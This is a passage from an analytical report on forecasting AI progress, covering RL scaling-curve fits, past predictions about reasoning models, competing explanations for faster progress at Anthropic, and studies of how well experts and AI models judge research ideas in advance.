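| More precise arithmetic in the last layer (early recipe) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Room for longer answers (final recipe) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (final recipe) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model (final recipe) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The loss function, the formula used to score each adjustment, also had a large effect. Other choices, such as how to average results across answers, rescale rewards and penalise long answers, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Which choices affect the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the more precise arithmetic from the final recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, because other improvements had already dealt with the same instability.

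A choice that raises a model's eventual performance can look bad early on. Based on the fitted values, the model with shorter answers had made 79 per cent of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the one with longer answers had made only 18 per cent but went on to finish higher. A lab that compared the two at that point and ignored the shape of the curves would have picked the model with shorter answers.

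### How much did the early part predict?

For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding roughly the first 1,500, when results improve in a different pattern. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

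The forecast was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. The fitted midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours, so the model had already made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. In the smaller runs, the fits used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 8,000, and the corresponding figures are 90 and 97 per cent. Khatri and colleagues showed that a curve that has nearly levelled off will continue to do so, but not that anyone could find the ceiling from the first tenth of the rise.

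Even that late in the run, the forecast depended on the formula. A power law fitted to the same results predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500 lowered the power law's predicted ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

Two later studies confirm that the ceiling is hard to find earlier in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve, which has a ceiling, and a formula without one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. The two were almost indistinguishable. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code began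 to level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also finds the ceiling hard to identify early and instead measures the current rate of improvement. In its experiments, a model's pretraining loss was a very good predictor of its performance after a given amount of RL.

### Why these fits can work when fits to dates fail

The fits to RL runs use the same kind of curve that failed on METR's time horizons, but under far better conditions. Researchers choose how much compute to spend, so they can go past the curve's midpoint before they extrapolate, while someone fitting a curve to dates has to wait for the midpoint and may not recognise it. They can also repeat a run to measure the noise, and extend it to check the forecast within weeks.

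The most important difference is that these experiments hold the method, model and training data fixed throughout an RL run. Historically, developers have switched to better methods all the time, and each new method can raise the performance ceiling.

For the same reason, the fitted ceiling applies to one recipe, not to RL as a research direction. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.71 by changing the arithmetic, the model and other parts of the recipe. A forecaster could predict every run correctly and still badly underestimate what RL would deliver after researchers improved the recipe. The forecasting method also may not work for every kind of RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments.

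### From loss to useful ability

Users care about what a model can do, so predicting its loss is not enough. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or suddenly jumped.

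The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Researchers compare models trained on different datasets by measuring their loss on a separate body of text. On one question-answering task, changing that text reversed which training data appeared better. Performance on another task, CommonsenseQA, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in a second, which offered a different number of possible answers. The 39 per cent comes from one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate, but it is too low to justify assuming a smooth trend without checking.

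Apple researchers had more success predicting benchmark scores directly from compute, without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used the formula −ln Q = K/C^α for 12 benchmarks, where C is compute and Q is the share of correct answers after allowing for guessing. The researchers fitted it to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of public models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws.

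These replies show that benchmark scores are more predictable than the 39 per cent suggests, at least for short extrapolations. But they don't solve the problem of sudden jumps. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than guessing. If every small model scores no better than guessing, there are no runs to fit the formula to, and a forecaster can't tell whether the ability will appear at ten times the compute, at a thousand times or never.

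How well loss predicts ability also depends on what researchers change. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities when trained on the same data, even if their architectures differ. This relationship does not hold when the data change or, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed, when models are trained with RL.

A single figure for a method's gain can hide large differences between subjects. Magic estimates its compute-equivalent gain over the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 21× on mathematics papers, 48× on private code and 127× on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic also briefly trained two of its models with RL on mathematics. The larger model had used ten times as much pretraining compute, and its loss on the worked solutions was 9 per cent lower. It solved 72 per cent of the test problems and the smaller model solved 31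 per cent, a gap that no one could have predicted from the difference in loss alone.

### Which directions suit a cheap test?

Small experiments work best for testing changes to a model's design or optimizer. Researchers can keep the data fixed and compare loss at several sizes. If they tune the old method as carefully as the new one, they can be fairly confident about a run ten times larger. Confidence should fall quickly beyond that, especially when the two methods are close.

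Small experiments can also help researchers choose between training datasets, but they need a measure other than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project that compared 25 datasets. The probability that small models assigned to correct answers predicted how the datasets would rank when used to train a one-billion-parameter model, with 0.01 per cent of the larger model's compute. However, a ranking is easier to predict than the size of a gain, and a one-billion-parameter model is still small.

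Labs can compare RL recipes with a moderate amount of compute by using one model and one kind of problem, but each run has to go well past its midpoint, and some faults appear only later. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a widely used recipe from DeepSeek did so after 6,000. A test that stopped at 3,000 would have missed both problems. Other subjects need separate tests, since Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts for coding and planning were much less reliable than those for mathematics.

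Directions that depend on an ability small models lack are the hardest to test. The RL methods in these studies learn from differences between a model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem. If a small model fails every time, it has nothing to learn from, and the method appears useless. A larger model that succeeds once in sixteen attempts could improve rapidly with the same method. Using easier problems partly avoids this, but the forecaster then has to assume that progress on them will carry over to harder ones. Training on tasks that take days has the same problem, and each attempt is expensive, so even a modest test may need a strong model and a large budget.

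## Did forecasters foresee what reasoning models would deliver?

Reasoning models are the best recent test of this kind of forecasting. While the gains were still arriving, several people published dated predictions of how much RL would improve models, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

### What outsiders knew, and when

OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025). Outsiders had little more than leaks and hires to go on until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Later releases gradually revealed how much compute reinforcement learning was using.

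| Date | Release | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Scores on a hard mathematics competition rose steadily with each multiplication of RL compute or thinking time, but OpenAI left the amounts off its charts |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A Chinese lab published its method and roughly matched o1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic had a reasoning model too |
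| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL compute as for o1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI's chart suggested that RL had used as much compute as pretraining |

The first forecasts were optimistic because RL was still cheap. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1 million on R1's RL stage, when leading labs often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Epoch's *The promise of reasoning models* argued that R1's results had improved with RL compute much as scaling laws would suggest, so, as with pretraining, budgets a few orders of magnitude larger should soon bring much better results.

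### Where would the gains end?

In May 2025, Epoch examined how long RL compute could keep growing so fast. OpenAI had increased it tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, while the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute could grow faster than total training compute only while it was a small share of that total.

Epoch put R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest training runs used more than 10^26, at least 170 times as many. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months, or about 11 if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch concluded that RL might reach the limit within a year, after which its compute could grow only as fast as total training compute and progress in reasoning might slow. It was less sure about the slowdown, since better data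 or algorithms might keep progress fast. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic also said early that year that they couldn't sustain their rate of RL scaling.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, applied similar reasoning to time horizons soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. He suggested that time horizons were growing faster because RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute, and that it had almost caught up. If the extra growth stopped soon, it would bring METR's older trend forward by less than a year in total. He also doubted that total compute would keep growing at the same pace after 2026, because there was too little talk of companies building five-gigawatt data-centre campuses by 2028. After that he expected growth to slow even further, since one such campus would cost about $200 billion.

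In October 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, examined how much each increase in compute improves performance. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score on the mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 roughly matched this rate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26 to 88 per cent.

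This was still worthwhile while RL used little compute. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1, or by 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 units to 11. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which no company could afford. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, progress would depend on letting models think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. At the end of the year, *AI in 2025*, a review of the field, also predicted that more RL would help less than it had in 2025. It added that larger pretraining runs would have to wait for inference chips that could handle bigger models.

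In a March 2025 "bear case", Thane Ruthenis predicted that RL would make language models reliable tools for particular tasks but would not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. Ruthenis expected tricks such as longer reasoning to improve other work only by a fixed amount.

Ruthenis based this forecast on how reasoning models had improved. Each model seemed to reason well only up to a certain length, and OpenAI had to use much more compute to extend it, whereas a model that had learned a general method of reasoning should be able to apply it for as long as a problem required. Ruthenis expected the same of agents, for which slightly longer tasks would require steeply rising amounts of compute. A commenter on the forecast disagreed, arguing that RL on many varied environments should teach skills that carry over to new ones. The disagreement turned mainly on whether skills would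 carry over in this way, which RL's results in mathematics and programming could not settle.

### The slowdown that didn't come

Overall progress did not slow on the predicted schedule. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By then, the year in Epoch's forecast had passed and Ord's forecast was eight months old.

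Nesov's estimate of the total effect was also too low. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about three times what METR's older trend would give if extended from GPT-5. At a doubling time of seven months, that is a lead of about 11 months gained in half a year, on top of any lead GPT-5 already had. But Nesov gave the estimate only for the case where the acceleration stopped soon. His doubts about future data centres concern models of 2028 and later, so they remain untested.

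RL compute may well have reached its limit on schedule. xAI's chart suggests that the company's RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute by July 2025, and Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Labs often keep these figures confidential, so outsiders can't check. If RL compute did reach its limit, it is unclear why capability kept rising at the same pace.

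Part of the answer is probably that pretraining took over some of the work. OpenAI offers a rough test. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article by a semiconductor research firm, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to improve again only with GPT-5.3, in February 2026. Epoch's scores for OpenAI's standard models allow a comparison of the two periods:

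| Models compared | Pretraining | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 | Almost unchanged | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Almost unchanged | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Improving | 13.5 |

A slight slowdown followed by a recovery would follow from Epoch and Ord's reasoning if better pretraining then restored the pace. But the evidence is thin. With the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score alone, the rate in the middle row could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points a year.

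If this reading is right, the resource arguments correctly described one research direction but wrongly forecast total progress. Ord started from the view that pretraining had stalled, and *AI in 2025* predicted that it would remain stalled until better chips arrived. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems and predicted that progress would speed up, which is closer to what happened.

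Ord's calculation also assumes that developers keep roughly the same training recipe, because he measured the gains from more compute with OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025. Better training problems or algorithms can raise the whole curve, as Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed on a smaller scale. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in 2025 against expecting a sudden leap from better RL environments. Labs had been acquiring better environments all along, so the existing trend already included the benefit.

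Ord did better on the importance of thinking time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The models' time horizons doubled about once a year, compared with every 182 days in an earlier study of models that could reason in writing. Redwood attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. That fits Ord's account, though it can't show how much of the benefit comes from longer reasoning and how much from better reasoning, which RL is supposed to teach.

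### Did the gains spread beyond checkable work?

Ruthenis's forecast is harder to score because "will not generalise much" sets no threshold. In programming, the prediction that models would manage slightly longer tasks was too pessimistic. The best time horizon rose from an hour and a half for o3 to around 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an eightfold increase in ten months.

The pattern across different kinds of work fits the forecast better. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, progress accelerated in programming and mathematics but not on a set of unusual tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds fairly strong evidence that the initial gain was very large, but only on some benchmarks, and calls its estimates highly uncertain. One reason is that nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning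 training, so the gap between them may include other improvements.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that models could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. A forecaster who applied the benchmark trend to all work would therefore have overestimated the gains on messy work, as Ruthenis had given reason to expect.

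### One speed-up or two?

The frontier's steady pace hides differences between companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist used these differences to argue that people were mistaking an old acceleration for a new one.

OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Apart from these changes, each company's pace was about constant. OpenAI led the field after its pace doubled, so for a while the frontier's trend was almost the same as that of OpenAI's models. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective doublings, so it was also faster after them, and it caught up.

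Each company's pace of AI progress has doubled once. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 doubling, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the later doubling needs a different explanation from the first, when it could be the result of large-scale RL arriving later at Anthropic.

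Totals can mislead in this way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

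Epoch's scores broadly support nostalgebraist's account of the two companies. OpenAI's standard models gained 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, as the table above implies, and 12.0 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Anthropic's gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 18.0 a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5. The later figure would be 22.4 if the period ended with Fable 5, which scored slightly higher than Opus 5, so the size of the change depends on the models chosen.

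Two details fit less well. First, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points more than its best model of four months earlier, but growth then slowed to 8.6 points a year until September 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the jump must have come from a small initial amount of RL, and the later, faster growth from scaling it up. Second, an Epoch AI analysis dates the first acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's time horizons. April is five months before o1-preview, so either the estimate is off or something other than reasoning models had already begun to help.

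### The case for AI-assisted research

The rival explanation is that Anthropic's AI systems now speed up its research. METR reached that conclusion after examining the company's internal data, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

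If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic lacked the full benefit of large-scale RL from March 2024 to October 2025, a doubling relative to that period could be Anthropic catching up, and OpenAI's pace after 2024 would be a fairer baseline. METR saw evidence that is unavailable to outsiders, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

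A one-time jump may also explain part of the gain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index and found that the data also fit a jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as an explanation, but if a jump accounts for part of the gain, AI-assisted research or RL accounts for less of it.

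### What data would tell them apart?

If coding agents doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, they should also have had a large effect at OpenAI, where researchers have strong agents too. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI figures from November 2026 as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July and the amount of code per person had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of experiments may depend on available compute, and agents could still help researchers choose better experiments.

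Pretraining loss offers another test because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on RL. If a company adopts large-scale RL late, its benchmark scores should rise faster, but its loss should not fall faster. If AI systems speed up research in general, loss should fall faster too. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which seems to support the AI-assisted research explanation.

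Catching up could also explain the acceleration. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it completed around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next large improvement followed five or six months later, and outside estimates are that the biggest training runs last three or four months. People working at an ordinary pace could have produced the whole acceleration by fixing the pretraining problem, applying the ideas they had saved up and then using compute that was already available. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but argues that any other explanation has to do better than this one.

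The two explanations also imply different things about the future pace of progress. A late adoption of RL raises the pace once, while AI-assisted research should keep raising it because each better model is also better at research. In December, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model scoring 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model. The gain was about as large as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and a commenter calculated that it was on trend. A steady pace fits nostalgebraist's view slightly better, but one model can't rule out a gradual acceleration.

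Monthly figures for Anthropic's RL compute would be the most direct evidence. If that compute increased many times over in 2025, just before the company's models began to improve faster, nostalgebraist's explanation would become much more likely. If it had already matched pretraining compute by early 2025, the explanation would fail.

### Which reasoning held up?

Trend extrapolation gave the best forecasts once reasoning models existed. Extending the pace of the 11 months before GPT-5 forward from that model's score gives an ECI score of 162.4 for June 2026, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. The match was that close by luck, since the scores are uncertain by about three points, but the forecasters who predicted a slowdown did worse.

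Arguments from resource limits helped forecasters understand RL but were misleading about frontier AI progress. Epoch's arithmetic was sound and gave a date that anyone could check. But predicting a slowdown in AI progress also required assuming that RL would remain the main source of gains and that researchers would not make it much more efficient. Epoch openly said the second assumption might be wrong, which is why its forecast has held up better than Ord's.

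Ruthenis reasoned from what the training signal can teach. That approach was poor at predicting how far models would get in programming but good at predicting where they would improve least. None of the other approaches distinguished between kinds of work.

Extrapolation failed badly when a forecast would have been most valuable. In June 2024, the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI score of 130. Adding the 6 points a year typical of models without reasoning gives about 142 for June 2026, which is 21 points too low. The analogy with pretraining worked much better when the trend changed, because it implied rapid gains from a method that was still cheap to scale up. But forecasters could draw the analogy only after reasoning models had arrived and OpenAI and DeepSeek had published curves showing that RL performance improved with compute.

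## How well do experts and AI models judge research ideas in advance?

Trend extrapolation and small experiments both need some results to work from. Before there are any, a lab or funder can rely only on the judgement of people who know the field and, more recently, of AI models. Several teams have tested that judgement by collecting opinions about ideas and comparing them with how the ideas turned out.

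### Which of two ideas will score better?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from AI papers and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. A typical pair was two methods for getting a model to break its own rules. Both results in a pair came from the same paper, so the conditions were more likely to be the same. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea too recent to be in the tested models' training data.

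Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs of research ideas about language models. Five specialists judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote counted as the experts' answer. The study compared these answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had extra training on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and a tool that looked up related papers.

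| Who predicted | Right answers out of 45 | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9 |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with extra training and paper search | 29 | 64.4 |

The experts did no better than chance, and they hardly agreed with one another. Each expert matched their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for five people tossing coins. The figure for the best experts is inflated because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 answers to pick and score them. With only 45 pairs, a panel whose true accuracy was anywhere from 35 to 63 per cent could plausibly have got 22 right, so the experts may have had some skill.

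On the full test set, the AI system was right 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 50 per cent, as did stronger models such as o3. A score of 50 per cent is a little better than it sounds, because each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25 per cent.

Researchers mostly publish methods that beat older ones, so the system could have learned simply to pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won. It was also right 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished projects, which it had no prior access to. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result using public leaderboards. Small models trained on past outcomes matched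 or beat frontier models at picking the better idea. Nobody has yet shown that these predictions help researchers decide what to work on.

Picking the better of two ideas is also easier than finding the next paradigm. Every pair counts equally in these tests, whether the winner was slightly better or ten times better. If one direction in twenty supplies most of the total gain, a judge could be right about nearly every pair and still miss that direction.

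### Ideas scored before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system, which reviewers had scored before anyone carried them out. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out. A panel of 58 experts then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

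The table shows average scores out of ten. The last column is the correlation between ideas' scores before and after the work was done, where 1 means the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly and 0 means they didn't help predict them.

| Ideas and what reviewers scored | On paper | After the work | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
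| Human, excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| AI, excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Human, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The reviewers could barely predict which ideas would be effective, whether the ideas came from humans or AI. Their average estimate of effectiveness was almost exactly right for the human ideas but wrong for the AI ideas. The AI proposals sounded better than the human ones but turned out, if anything, slightly worse.

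The reviewers' comments help explain why. Those who read only the written ideas often assumed that the method would work and scored the paper that would result. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Those who reviewed the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run, or had not been tested against a strong alternative. In six projects based on AI ideas, the researchers had also replaced the proposed evaluation by human judges with a cheaper automatic one, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusion.

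With so few ideas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these does. The study could therefore have missed moderate skill. The reviewers also disagree with each other, which would weaken the correlation even if the early scores were good. The study covers only prompting methods that one person can try in three months. Someone judging a new architecture may have more theory to use, but also has to guess how it will behave at a scale nobody has tried.

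### Matching the experts

Safety research often has no benchmark that could show which of two ideas was better, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences as the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The AI model being tested has to identify which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

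The researchers' first scores were nearly useless for this purpose, since other researchers agreed with the implied preferences only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only scores that a researcher had revised after discussion and was strongly confident in. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human accuracy at 77 per cent. A stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent. Both figures are for clear cases, and researchers would agree much less often about a typical pair.

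The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. The other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents. So general progress in AI has not brought steady progress on this test, though with 92 pairs a single model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

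Some of the models' failures occurred because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question. Their instructions included the same scoring guide the human researchers used, which said not to do this. Fable 5 got 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies less than 30 per cent on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* also objects that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web.

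A model that matched the researchers perfectly might still be a poor forecaster, because it would repeat their mistakes. Suppose the experts pick the idea that really works better with probability e, and a model agrees with them with probability a, regardless of whether they are right. The model is then right with probability:

a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

If the experts are right 60 per cent of the time, and the model agrees with them 60 per cent of the time whether they are right or wrong, the model is right 52 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement would raise that only to 60 per cent. If the experts are at chance, as they seemed to be in Wen and colleagues' test, agreeing with them doesn't help the model forecast. A model that disagreed mainly where the experts were wrong would score badly on TASTE but forecast well. The researchers were also judging whether a proposal was worth doing,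 which depends on how important the problem is as well as on whether the method will work.

### Choosing a question and designing an experiment

AI models do far better when someone else has chosen the problem and they can learn from results along the way. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. A model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

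The comparison measured how much experimental compute a model needed to match an expert's score, so a model that needed half as much as the expert counted as twice as good. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem. By this measure, the best models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results shows no such speed-up, so the faster trend may be partly due to compute multipliers magnifying small differences in score.

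The same split appears in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models using a leading scholar's published work. They found that the newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

This suggests that AI systems will make research directions easier to test sooner than they will reliably predict which ones will work. A lab with such systems could try more directions and rely less on anyone's judgement, at least for ideas that a modest experiment can test.

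### Do grant reviewers pick the research that matters?

Funding agencies have scored research proposals for decades and kept the records. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications, even after controlling for the applicant's earlier record. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with scores in the best fifth and found that, within that group, the scores were poor at distinguishing productive projects from unproductive ones.

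Both findings can be true. Reviewers may be able to separate strong proposals from weak ones but unable to rank the strong ones, and funders have to choose among them.

There is also a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose the correlation between scores and later success would be 0.5 if an agency funded every project. If it funds only the top fifth, the correlation among funded projects drops to about 0.26 because their scores vary less. A record of only funded projects therefore understates how well reviewers predict success. The same would be true of a lab's record of the research directions it chose to pursue.

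Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, because papers on fashionable topics or by famous authors attract more of them. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure AI models' research taste, asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure.

### Opinions about whole directions

Judging a whole research direction means judging many ideas at once, including ones nobody has had yet. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

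Their answers are hard to prove right or wrong because the question had no deadline and people can disagree about whether a reasoning model with better training data is a "current approach" or something new. The answers are also of little use for predicting the next large gain, because someone can believe that language models will never reach AGI and still expect the next five years of progress to come from them.

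Forecasting questions with dates are more useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

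Knowing the field helped, since the experts gave the right answer almost four times as much probability as the other group did, but both groups considered it very unlikely. One striking question isn't enough to judge their overall accuracy. The tournament took place two years before the first reasoning model, though, so the result illustrates how forecasts go wrong when a new paradigm arrives between the prediction and the outcome.

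The institute's later panel, LEAP, mostly forecasts AI's effects. According to a collection of predictions by the forum writer jessicata, the panel expects AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1 to 7 per cent by 2030, and the share of working hours that involve AI from 2 to 18 per cent. These forecasts depend on total progress and don't require predicting which method will produce it. The Metaculus question about whether transformers will still lead in 2027 concerns a specific method, but predicting whether that method will keep its lead is easier than naming its successor.

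### A 75 per cent forecast

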